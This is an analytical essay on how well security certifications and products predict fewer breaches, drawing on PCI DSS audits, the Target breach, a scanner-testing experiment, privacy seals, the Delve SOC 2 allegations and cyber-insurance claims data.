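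Some breached firms had passed their audits. The supermarket chain Hannaford passed its most recent one before hackers took more than 4 million card numbers, according to Digital Transactions' *Study: About One-Fifth of Breached Entities Were PCI-Compliant*. Digital Transactions' *It's Not Perfect, But PCI Helps Secure Card Data, Study Finds* reports that assessors had also deemed two breached payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, compliant. Verizon's breach report for 2009 found that 21% of its breached clients subject to the PCI standard had passed their last annual assessment.

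So about a fifth of the victims were compliant if that means they had passed their last assessment, but none were if it means that an investigator found every requirement met after the theft. Before a theft, a customer, bank or regulator can see only whether the firm passed its assessment.

Chance does not plausibly explain why none of the 300 victims was found fully compliant. In 2014, 20% of the firms Verizon assessed were fully compliant at their interim check. If compliance made no difference and the victims resembled those firms, about 60 of the 300 should have been compliant. Even if only 5% of the firms at risk were compliant, about 15 victims should have been, and the probability of finding none would be about one in five million. Either full compliance prevents nearly every breach, or investigators are very unlikely to judge a firm compliant once it has been breached.

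The first possibility is hard to believe, partly because Verizon itself calls the standard a minimum baseline and no guarantee of security. Verizon's director of risk intelligence, Wade Baker, told Digital Transactions that trusted administrators sometimes "go rogue" and that "you can't really regulate and protect against that." If he is right, at least a few of the victims should have been fully compliant firms with a dishonest employee.

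The second possibility has a simple explanation. If a firm has a 99% chance of meeting each of 300 requirements, and the chances are independent, it meets all 300 only about 5% of the time. An investigator who looks for a failure will usually find one, and Verizon warns that a single uncontrolled Wi-Fi access point or unencrypted drive could be enough. Verizon also concedes that, even under version 4.0.1, whether a requirement is in place remains "largely a matter of subjective opinion." If investigators treat the theft as evidence that the firm failed to protect its data, then no breached firm can count as compliant, and the claim would be true even if the standard were useless.

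Every breached firm in the 2014 data had failed on both secure software and logging, and either failure can let a thief get in or stay in. But 80% of Verizon's ordinary clients were not fully compliant either, so most of them would also have counted as "noncompliant at the time" if thieves had struck that week. In a fair test, investigators would examine breached and unbreached firms without knowing which were which.

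The 21% figure is more useful because it concerns a pass that outsiders could have known about. Testing whether a pass predicts fewer breaches also requires the share of comparable firms that held one. If half did, the formula above implies that firms with a pass were breached at about a quarter of the rate of firms without one, but if only 21% did, the two rates were the same. Verizon's 22% from the 2010 report can't be used as that share, since it counts firms that were compliant when first assessed, and many others pass after fixing what the assessor found. The 21% figure comes from at most 57 investigations.

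### Target, 2013

The best-known breach of a certified firm happened at Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States. Mulligan (2014), the company's chief financial officer, told the Senate in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* that Target's systems were certified compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, having met about 300 requirements. The company also had firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools to stop data from leaving.

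The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. Committee staff wrote it before Target had finished its own forensic examination, so some details are provisional. The thieves first emailed malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management, and stole its login details. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that didn't scan in real time.

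The thieves entered Target's network on November 12. How they got from there to the cash registers is unclear. Between November 15 and 28 they put malware on a few registers, and by November 30 it was on most of Target's registers. The malware copied card data from a register's memory while the data was briefly unencrypted.

Around November 28, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behavior on a server. On November 30 the thieves installed more malware to carry the stolen data out of the network, and a detection system from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts that implicated the same server. It raised more alerts when the thieves installed updated versions of the malware around midnight on December 2. It also identified the outside servers the data was going to. FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to,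 and the security team did not act on the alerts.

The thieves began moving data out on December 2 and continued for about two weeks. On December 12 the Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. Target confirmed the intrusion on December 15, removed the malware from nearly all its registers that day, and told the public on December 19, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs first reported the breach. The thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people, and at least 12 million people were in both groups.

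Mulligan testified that some of the intruders' activity reached Target's security staff and that they evaluated it. They apparently judged that it needed no action, which is a little different from the common claim that Target ignored its alarms. Target's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases daily. The Senate staff point out that FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and could have been mistaken for a false positive if the system raised alerts often. It is much harder to audit whether reviewers will recognize an important alert than to confirm that a firm reviews its alerts.

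It is unclear whether Target was still compliant in November. The Senate Commerce Committee staff link the attack to several PCI requirements, such as removing default accounts and monitoring critical files for changes. Other requirements may not have applied. For example, the standard required two-factor login for remote access to payment networks, but the contractor's billing system was not technically part of Target's payment system. Target's assessor had evaluated the part of the network that handled card data, but the thieves entered through a different part.

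This case shows that a firm can have a recent certificate and a product that detects the attack, and still lose the data because the product only raises alerts and nobody follows them up. A firm that runs an AI guardrail in inspect-only mode also depends on its staff to act on alerts. A single case can't show how often certified firms suffer breaches.

### The defenders' reply

The standard's defenders answer that these firms had stopped complying between audits. "Companies suck in their gut for inspection and then exhale once it's all over," Baker told Prince (2010), in *Verizon: PCI-Compliant Businesses See Fewer Data Breaches*. He still thought the yearly effort was worthwhile, because temporary improvement is better than steady decline.

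There is good evidence that compliance lapses between assessments. Verizon's 2015 report looked at firms that had passed a full assessment and were due for another, typically about nine months later. Only 28.6% were still fully compliant. Nearly all the firms in the 2024 edition had passed before, but the share found fully compliant at the interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 43.4% in 2020 and 14.3% in 2023. Verizon thinks the work of moving to version 4.0 of the standard contributed to the last drop.

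The 2023 percentages are consistent with nine passes among about 63 firms, and the 2022 percentages with 11 among 34, so a few firms could move the trend noticeably. A firm also fails if it lacks a single required control, so the pass rate can fall while average compliance improves. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of firms that passed halved, but the share of required controls that the average firm lacked also fell, from 7.7% to 4.5%.

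The reply supports the standard but weakens the case for relying on the certificate. If most firms no longer comply nine months after passing, their last pass is weak evidence about their security today. Target's breach began six to ten weeks after its certification, so if a lapse in compliance explains the breach, it happened within ten weeks of certification.

Some firms may also never have complied. Verizon acknowledges that an assessor can miss problems, and that an assessment covers only a sample of sites, devices and systems. After a breach, it is hard to tell a firm that stopped complying from one whose assessor missed something. To distinguish them, someone other than the assessor would have to check certified firms soon after they pass.

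## Independent checks on certifiers and certified firms

Outsiders can rarely check whether a firm deserved its certificate. Researchers have tested payment-card scans by ordering them for an online shop they had deliberately made insecure, and have checked privacy seals by running automated tests on the websites that displayed them. In 2026, a leak also let outsiders compare hundreds of draft SOC 2 reports.

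A certificate can mislead because the test is too weak to find problems, or because the certifier finds problems and passes the client anyway, perhaps to keep its business. It is also possible that nobody did the testing, as an anonymous critic alleges about the leaked reports. Each failure needs a different remedy, and there is much better evidence of weak tests than of fabrication.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

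In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the scans that many online merchants have to pass under PCI DSS. They built a shop called BuggyCart from OpenCart, free software that merchants use, and planted 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. The shop had customer accounts, a shopping cart and a checkout connected to a fake payment service. They put it online shortly before each scan and took it down right afterward so that no real customer would enter a card number.

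Some of the flaws were in the network setup, such as a database that anyone on the internet could reach or an expired encryption certificate. Others were in outdated or badly configured software. Eight were in the shop's own code, including two login forms open to *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them. The last six were in how the shop stored data, such as keeping card numbers as plain text. A scanner can't detect those six, so a scan could find only the other 29. The rules require a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass.

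The researchers tried six scanning services. Four were on the PCI Security Standards Council's approved list, and two sold PCI scans without being on it. They used free trials for two of the six, with the same features as the paid versions, and spent $1,198 on the other four. With each service, they ordered a first scan with every flaw switched on, fixed only what the service told them to fix, and then ordered another scan to get the shop certified. A certified shop could have any of the flaws that remained at that point.

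| Service | Price per year | Approved | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified | Flaws found but left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Scanner 2 did best and was the only one that made the researchers fix everything it found. But the shop it certified still had seven flaws that the rules required it to fix, including both SQL injection holes, unlimited password guesses, and sensitive information sent over an unencrypted connection.

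Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's system and gave the same results for a sixth of the price, so the six services amount to only five separate tests. The researchers chose the services partly for their reputation and price, so the sample can't show how common bad scans are, or whether approved services are better than unapproved ones. The researchers also couldn't name the services because some vendors' terms forbid publishing benchmark results, so merchants have little information about which scanners work.

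### Flaws missed and flaws excused

Rahaman and colleagues say in their abstract that all six services broke the Council's scanning guidelines, but in the body of the paper they say five did. Both counts can be right, though they don't explain the difference. Five services certified the shop despite finding flaws that it should have had to fix. The sixth, Scanner 2, didn't do that, but it missed flaws that the guidelines require a scanner to look for. Counting misses as well brings the total to six.

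Missing a flaw and excusing one probably have different causes. Some flaws are hard to find from outside. Each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, yet five of the six found none of the eight flaws in the shop's code, and Scanner 2 found two. The researchers then ran four general website scanners on seven flaws that all the PCI services had missed. Together, those scanners found only two of the seven, so a merchant may not have been able to buy a much better scan at any price. The shop's currency menu also caused Scanner 2 to report an SQL injection hole that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate.

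All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers close it. The other four passed the shop anyway, so technical difficulty can't explain the excused flaws. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict vendor may lose customers who get tired of failing. They didn't test that explanation, and some vendors may have read the guidelines differently. But a randomized trial of auditors has tested whether incentives of this kind affect results.

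The Council is well placed to address this because vendors need its approval. To get it, a vendor has to pay a fee and pass a supervised test on a website with planted flaws. The Council told the researchers that it keeps changing this test to stop vendors from learning the answers, and that it routinely warns vendors or removes them from the list after complaints. It also said that the test leaves out flaws with a severity score below 4 out of 10, but that doesn't explain the misses, since the two SQL injection holes scored 9.8. The Council passed the paper on to the companies that run the approval tests.

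### Real shops and the audits nobody tested

Rahaman and colleagues next built a scanner that could check for 17 of the 29 flaws without disturbing a live website. In 2019 they ran it on 1,203 sites that accepted payment cards. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing a scan, and 43% had two or more. The scanner seems accurate for the flaws it checks, since the researchers found only one false alarm when they manually reviewed its results on 100 of the sites.

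The 86% depends heavily on a single flaw. On 63% of the sites, pages loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. Thieves use such scripts to copy card numbers, but Scanner 2 was the only service in the first experiment that looked for this flaw. If it didn't count, between 43% and 66% of the sites should still have failed. The lower limit includes only the 520 sites with at least two disqualifying flaws. The upper limit adds the 271 sites that had only other flaws, assuming the two groups don't overlap.

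The most dangerous problems were less common. Sensitive information traveled unencrypted on 14% of the sites, and 9% ran a version of a remote-access program with known security flaws. None accepted a default database password. More popular sites were better protected. The database port was open on 27 of 105 sites near the bottom of a list of the million most visited, compared with none of the 288 near the top.

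Rahaman and colleagues didn't check whether these shops had passed a scan. They assumed most had, because banks are supposed to require one. Some shops may never have sent their bank a passing report, and the researchers suspect that banks examine the reports poorly. The 86% therefore measures how well the whole system enforces the standard, more than how often scanners pass shops that should fail.

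Flaws also don't always lead to thefts, and neither experiment compared incidents at certified and uncertified shops. A certified shop could therefore have many flaws and still be safer than it would have been without the scan. The first experiment gives some reason to expect this. Scanner 3, the least thorough service, still made the researchers set a database password, hide the site's file directories and turn off a risky server setting. A merchant who had neglected all three would be better off for buying the scan.

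The researchers left out on-site audits because the vast majority of merchants don't need one, and because testing an audit this way requires the cooperation of a firm that performs them. The experiment therefore can't show the thoroughness of the assessments that Target and Hannaford passed before their breaches.

Merchants that don't need an audit rely on the scan and a self-assessment questionnaire, and the questionnaire is hard to check. By the researchers' count, a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions (9%) in the longest version. Most of the others concern company policies and what the merchant's software does, so the bank has to take the merchant's word for them. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, apart from the fines that can follow a breach.

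### Website privacy seals

Website seals are easier to check on a large scale because anyone can visit the sites that display them. Edelman compared sites that held TRUSTe's privacy seal with sites that didn't, using ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

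Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without it. One seal holder offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week. Another made advertising software that could get onto people's computers without their consent and reinstalled itself after they removed it.

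One objection is that the sites with seals tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Seal holders still did worse, though by less.

A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe hadn't promised. TRUSTe's rules for the privacy seal didn't restrict how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could bombard its visitors with email and still deserve the seal. TRUSTe said in its defense that every site had to make some change before certification. That is compatible with Edelman's result, because a site could rewrite its privacy policy and keep sending spam. Even if the defense is true, visitors would have been wrong to take the seal as a sign of general good behavior.

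LaRose and Rifon, in an earlier study that Edelman cites, avoided this mismatch by looking at privacy itself. They scored the policies of 200 sites by hand and found that the certified sites allowed more invasive data collection.

TRUSTe also rarely punished anyone. It reported revoking two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to. TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, so it had little short-term reason to be stricter. It also had a small staff that relied mainly on complaints and on what sites reported about themselves.

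The share of untrustworthy sites on TRUSTe's full membership list rose from 0 of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Adverse selection theory predicts this increase if customers are slow to learn that a seal has lost its value. But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor rated them.

BBBOnline, a competing program, had stricter entry requirements. A site had to join its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy, but the numbers are too small for this to be more than weak evidence that strict certification works. If those sites had been no different from the rest, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7%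 of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman estimated that BBBOnline sites were more likely than others to be untrustworthy, although that result wasn't statistically significant either.

Strict certification was also hard to sustain. The BBBOnline privacy program issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and later closed to new applicants. BBBOnline's less demanding Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy program's members.

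We can't tell from these comparisons whether the seals changed how any site behaved. But a visitor deciding whether to trust a site would have done better to ignore TRUSTe's seal than to rely on it.

### The Delve allegations

In a SOC 2 audit, the independent accountant is supposed to design the tests, carry them out and record the results. Many companies now buy software that gathers the evidence and helps with the paperwork. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells such software. It promised to use AI agents to get companies through certification in days instead of weeks or months, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

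In December 2025 Delve's clients received an anonymous email alleging that their draft audit reports were fraudulent. The sender had found links to the drafts in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that the clients' audit reports remained valid. In March 2026 DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone whose employer had used Delve's software and who worked with people at other client companies on the analysis. Their central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without doing real tests.

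DeepDelver searched the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak for one stock sentence about software that scans employees' devices, and found it in 493. The shared sentence doesn't show that the reports are nearly identical. It comes from the part of the report that describes the company, where template text is unsurprising and not necessarily dishonest.

The test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type 2 reports, each covering about three months. According to DeepDelver, they all had the same test procedures and conclusions. Every report stated that the auditor couldn't test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. Every report also stated that there had been no significant staff changes and no security incidents, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same word each time.

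Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers in three months, the probability that all 259 lost none would be less than one in 500,000. So the conclusion about departing customers was almost certainly false for at least one company.

Some of the drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in the description of its business. In one test entry, somebody had typed "g" as the company's name, and the resulting document still included an independent auditor's report.

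In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies faking anything. It says it supplies software and a draft for customers to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It says shared wording is normal because customers adopt standard sets of controls and the auditors provide the templates. DeepDelver also described ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve calls such documents starting points that customers are responsible for correcting.

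This would explain the stock sentences, and also the premature verdicts if the auditors later replaced them with their own findings. DeepDelver responds that the final reports matched the drafts word for word, apart from things like signatures. If so, either the auditors tested hundreds of companies and reached identical conclusions, with the same missing word, or they didn't write the conclusions themselves. But DeepDelver shows this comparison for only a few companies. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence, because they should record what the auditors tested and for whom, but outsiders can't see them.

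Delve's clients list their security measures on public "trust pages". Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, notes that DeepDelver examined 322 of these pages and reported identical sets of SOC 2 controls on 321. This is evidence against any claim that Delve tailors each client's program, but it can't show whether an auditor tested the controls.

DeepDelver also admits that the author's own employer went along with it. The company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. It then used Delve's software to answer customers' security questionnaires, sometimes falsely. By this account, quite a few large customers never looked at the report. Others asked for documents such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The company had never commissioned one, and it lost several deals because it couldn't get through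 these reviews quickly enough. If the account is accurate, a few follow-up questions were enough to expose problems that the audit report had missed.

### What happened after the leak

Around April 3, 2026, Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory and asked the founders to leave its program. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly explained that trust had broken down. An investor's decision about its own members doesn't establish who wrote the audit conclusions.

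Delve later stopped all automation that interacted with its audit workflows, according to a summary titled *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*. It also began rebuilding its network of auditors and offered active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The founders blamed the leak on a malicious actor who had bought access to the platform to steal data. Offering repeat audits is consistent with guilt, but an innocent company with worried customers might well do the same.

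As of April 4, neither the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, nor US health-privacy or securities regulators had taken formal action, according to Analytics Drift. In a related dispute, a plaintiff filed a class action on April 1 against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, after hackers breached it. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames Mercor's trust in Delve, but the suit it describes alleges that Mercor itself failed to maintain basic protections. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) had warned that if a certificate is flawed, the company that relied on it may be liable.

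The AICPA did act on the wider problem through *peer review*, in which accountants check samples of other accounting firms' work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes new guidance for these reviewers, without naming Delve. It warns of SOC 2 audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers should mark such audits "nonconforming", meaning that the firm broke professional standards in an important way. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, said that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". This shows that the AICPA considers the problem real, but it isn't a finding about any particular company.

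The most useful change is that the AICPA now tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another client's. If reviewers see signs of trouble, such as audits that finish unreasonably fast, they may compare several reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. In some cases, an expert also rechecks the reviewer's conclusions. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of these review teams on June 1, 2026. It has separately proposed changes to the criteria that SOC 2 auditors use, with comments open until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

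Comparing reports should catch an auditor who copies them, but it won't catch one who honestly gives every client too weak a test, because that auditor's reports can differ and still miss the same flaws. Detecting a weak test requires something like BuggyCart, where the checker already knows the flaws.

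## Insurance claims from certified firms and from buyers of security products

Insurers know what defenses a client had and whether the client later made a claim, so they can look at losses directly, unlike researchers who plant flaws. The strongest figure in favor of any certificate comes from their data. Organizations with Cyber Essentials, the basic British certificate, are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than organizations without it. Insurers have also compared clients by the security products they use, and buying such a product is the closest parallel to buying a guardrail.

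### Where the 92% comes from

*A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification, and doesn't mention how many firms or claims the figure covers. Anne W, who wrote it, is head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency behind the scheme.

A British organization qualifies for the free policy if it certifies its whole operation, has a turnover under £20 million and opts in, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC. The insurer, AIG, pays up to £25,000 for costs such as legal advice, data recovery, extortion and lost business. The organization pays the first £1,000. The policy doesn't cover money stolen electronically, though financial fraud was the most common kind of claim at the American cyber insurer At-Bay in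 2025, at 30% of the total, according to its *InsurSec Report 2026*.

An earlier version of the figure was 80%, based on claims from 2022. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, describes the comparison group for that version as organizations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. This strengthens the comparison, because both groups can claim for the same things. But certified firms get the policy free by ticking a box, while uncertified firms presumably paid for it. Firms that pay for insurance are more likely to expect trouble, and to remember that they are insured when it comes.

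The number of claims depends on how many incidents firms have and on what share of them they claim for:

(ratio of claims) = (ratio of incidents) × (ratio of shares claimed).

A 92% reduction in claims means a claims ratio of 0.08. Certified firms would have that ratio if they had 92% fewer incidents and were just as likely to claim for each one, or if they had 60% fewer incidents and were a fifth as likely to claim for each one (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). Low claiming is plausible, as Assured (2025) reports a British government finding that policyholders rarely claim, even when eligible, because they worry about the cost.

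The published figures aren't adjusted for firm size, industry or earlier incidents, and they don't include claim counts, so chance could matter a lot. If a group of uncertified firms made 25 claims, an equally large certified group would make five under the 80% figure and two under the 92% figure. The scheme's five basic controls didn't change between the two versions, so a difference of a few claims explains the improvement as well as anything else does.

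The insurer behind the 92% figure divided firms by whether they held a certificate. Some uncertified firms will have had all five controls, and the comparison can't show which controls helped. Officials have nevertheless treated the figure as conclusive. Clark, the minister for cyber security, said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024) that "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page credits the 92% to organizations with the scheme's "controls in place", and the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* cites it as evidence that the agency chose the right five controls.

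Differences in how often firms claim for their incidents are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because certified firms would have to claim for only a twelfth as large a share of incidents as other firms. The certificate is therefore probably a good predictor of fewer claims among small British firms. How much of the gap is a selection effect is unknown.

### What certified firms told the government

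The government's evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held a certificate, but its key findings are mostly about what people believed, which limits their use here. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Firms that had never been certified were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence.

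Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place even without certification. If they are right, certification changed little and most of the 92% is a selection effect. The evaluators suspected overconfidence here too, and some of the firms they interviewed said that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. The most common main reason for first getting certified was that a government contract required it (35%). Those firms are the most likely to have made changes they wouldn't otherwise have made.

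Clark also told the anniversary audience that organizations have fewer incidents involving third parties when they require those parties to hold the certificate. In the evaluation, published the same day, 8% of certificate holders said they had noticed fewer incidents since they started using the scheme to manage supply-chain risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell. The 8% figure may understate the scheme's effect, since only 15% of holders had made certification compulsory for their suppliers. Still, an impression shared by so few firms isn't good evidence that incidents fell.

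The survey also included 53 organizations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. A firm can therefore have a certified security management system and still lack some basic controls.

### The claim about 99% of vulnerabilities

DSIT also writes that the controls stop up to 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. That number comes from work by Such and colleagues, which Woods and Seymour (2024) describe and criticize in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. Such and colleagues invented four companies and designed a computer network for each. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of about ten thousand real ones and worked out which would affect the four networks. Of the 137 that did, the controls fully or partly mitigated 135 (98.5%).

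The study involved no attacker, gave every vulnerability equal weight, and assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many don't. Only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited, and attackers choose the ones that get them the most for the least effort. At that rate, they would exploit about seven of the study's 137 vulnerabilities. If those seven included the two that the controls failed to mitigate, the controls would have mitigated five of the seven, or 71%.

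Attackers also have other ways in. Almost half of the ransomware claims at the insurer Coalition in 2024 began with stolen login details, and about three in ten began with software vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.) Cyber Essentials covers user access, so it may help against stolen passwords, but a count of software flaws can't show whether it does.

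### Which purchased controls went with fewer claims

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that compared organizations' security measures with what later happened to them. The best predictor of incidents was the *attack surface*, meaning everything an outsider could try to break into. The second best was how quickly a firm installed security updates. They found little evidence about the value of specific firewalls or antivirus products.

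The insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported that organizations that used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to have a claim. Hardening means replacing weak default settings with secure ones and turning off what isn't needed. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the probability of a claim among firms that answered "no" by the probability among firms that answered "yes". Claims included notices of incidents that caused no insured loss.

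The last column of the table follows from the other two by Bayes' rule, assuming that both describe the same firms.

| Control | Claim likelihood without it, relative to with it | Firms that had it | Firms with claims that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 81% |
| Software limiting administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 16% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 67% |
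| Basic security monitoring | 2.19 | 88% | 77% |
| High-severity flaws patched within 7 days (target) | 2.19 | 24% | 13% |
| Critical flaws patched within 7 days (target) | 1.57 | 53% | 42% |
| Round-the-clock monitoring with further capabilities | 1.56 | 85% | 78% |

Nearly every firm had hardening tools, so the 5.58 ratio depends on a comparison with the 4% that didn't. Those firms were probably neglecting other things too. Even if hardening accounts for the whole ratio, about four-fifths of the firms with claims already had it, so a customer learns very little from knowing that a supplier uses hardening tools.

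The two rows on patching also suggest that some of these ratios measure general diligence. The ratio for fixing critical flaws quickly is smaller than the ratio for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous and fixing them quickly should prevent more claims. This may be because half of all firms aim to fix critical flaws within a week, while only the most diligent quarter aim to fix high-severity flaws that fast. Marsh McLennan tested each control by itself and warns that firms' controls are correlated, so multiplying the ratios together would not be valid.

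### Why multi-factor login did so well and so badly

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from an app. Woods and Seymour cite a study by Meyer and colleagues, which found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99%. In the Marsh McLennan data, MFA ranked last of eleven controls. Firms that required it for remote logins, administrator accounts and their most sensitive systems were 1.44 times less likely to have a claim, a reduction of about 31%.

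MFA ranked last, but the other ten controls were those that Marsh McLennan listed as having the strongest effects, so MFA may have had a stronger effect than many unlisted controls. The 31% figure is still far below 99%.

Much of the difference could come from counting firms instead of accounts. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a year without MFA and a 0.01% chance with it. Without MFA, the company is almost certain to lose at least one account. If it protects all 1,000, the probability falls to about 10%. If it protects only 900, the probability is still 67%, even though 90% of its accounts are 99% safer. Real attackers would raise it further by looking for the unprotected accounts.

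Claims can also start in ways that MFA doesn't affect, such as a flaw in the company's firewall. If 30% of claims begin with a stolen password, perfect MFA on every account would prevent at most 30% of claims. Marsh McLennan found a reduction of almost exactly that size, so the firm-level result doesn't prove that companies had installed MFA badly.

Woods and Seymour suggest another possible explanation, that the broker's clients may be large organizations with more capable enemies. A study of Google accounts supports this, since device-based MFA stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted ones. Firms at greater risk may also be quicker to adopt MFA. Taken separately, the questions about administrator accounts and sensitive systems had ratios of 0.85 and 0.84, meaning that firms with those protections had more claims, and MFA is unlikely to have caused the extra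 claims.

Selection can also make MFA look more effective than it is. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the likely reason is that firms with MFA are better prepared in general. The same preparedness could explain part of the 31%.

### Security products that went with more claims

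Buyers of some security products had more claims. Many firms buy a virtual private network, or VPN, so that staff can connect securely from outside the office. An on-premise VPN runs on a device in the firm's own network, and attackers can reach that device from the internet. According to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, clients using VPNs from Cisco or Citrix were 6.8 times as likely to have a ransomware attack as clients with no detectable VPN. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* gives At-Bay's figures for other brands: 5.8 for SonicWall, 5.5 for Palo Alto Networks and 5.3 for Fortinet.

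At-Bay adjusted for how common each product is, so a popular brand doesn't look dangerous just because it has many users. But this adjustment doesn't make the users comparable. A firm with an on-premise VPN has an internal network worth reaching, while a firm without one may keep everything in the cloud. The firm with the VPN may also be bigger. Woods and Seymour cite a study of web-hosting companies in which measures of size explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

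The products themselves are probably part of the problem. Among businesses insured by Coalition, those that exposed a Cisco ASA firewall to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those that did not. The ratio had been about two and a half in the previous two years, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and Coalition attributes the increase partly to critical vulnerabilities discovered in 2023. Differences between Cisco's customers and other businesses are unlikely to have grown fast enough to explain the increase. Coalition still calls these devices critical for protecting other systems, and a firm that removed its firewall without replacing it could easily end up worse off.

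Email filters are an even closer parallel to guardrails, since both screen messages for harmful content. In 2024, At-Bay's email-related claims rose by 30% overall but by 53% among clients with email security products. These are growth rates, so they don't show that buyers had more claims than nonbuyers. At-Bay attributes the rise to a change in the attacks. The filters are good at blocking malware and dangerous links, but they can miss a polished request to pay an invoice into a new bank account, because it contains neither.

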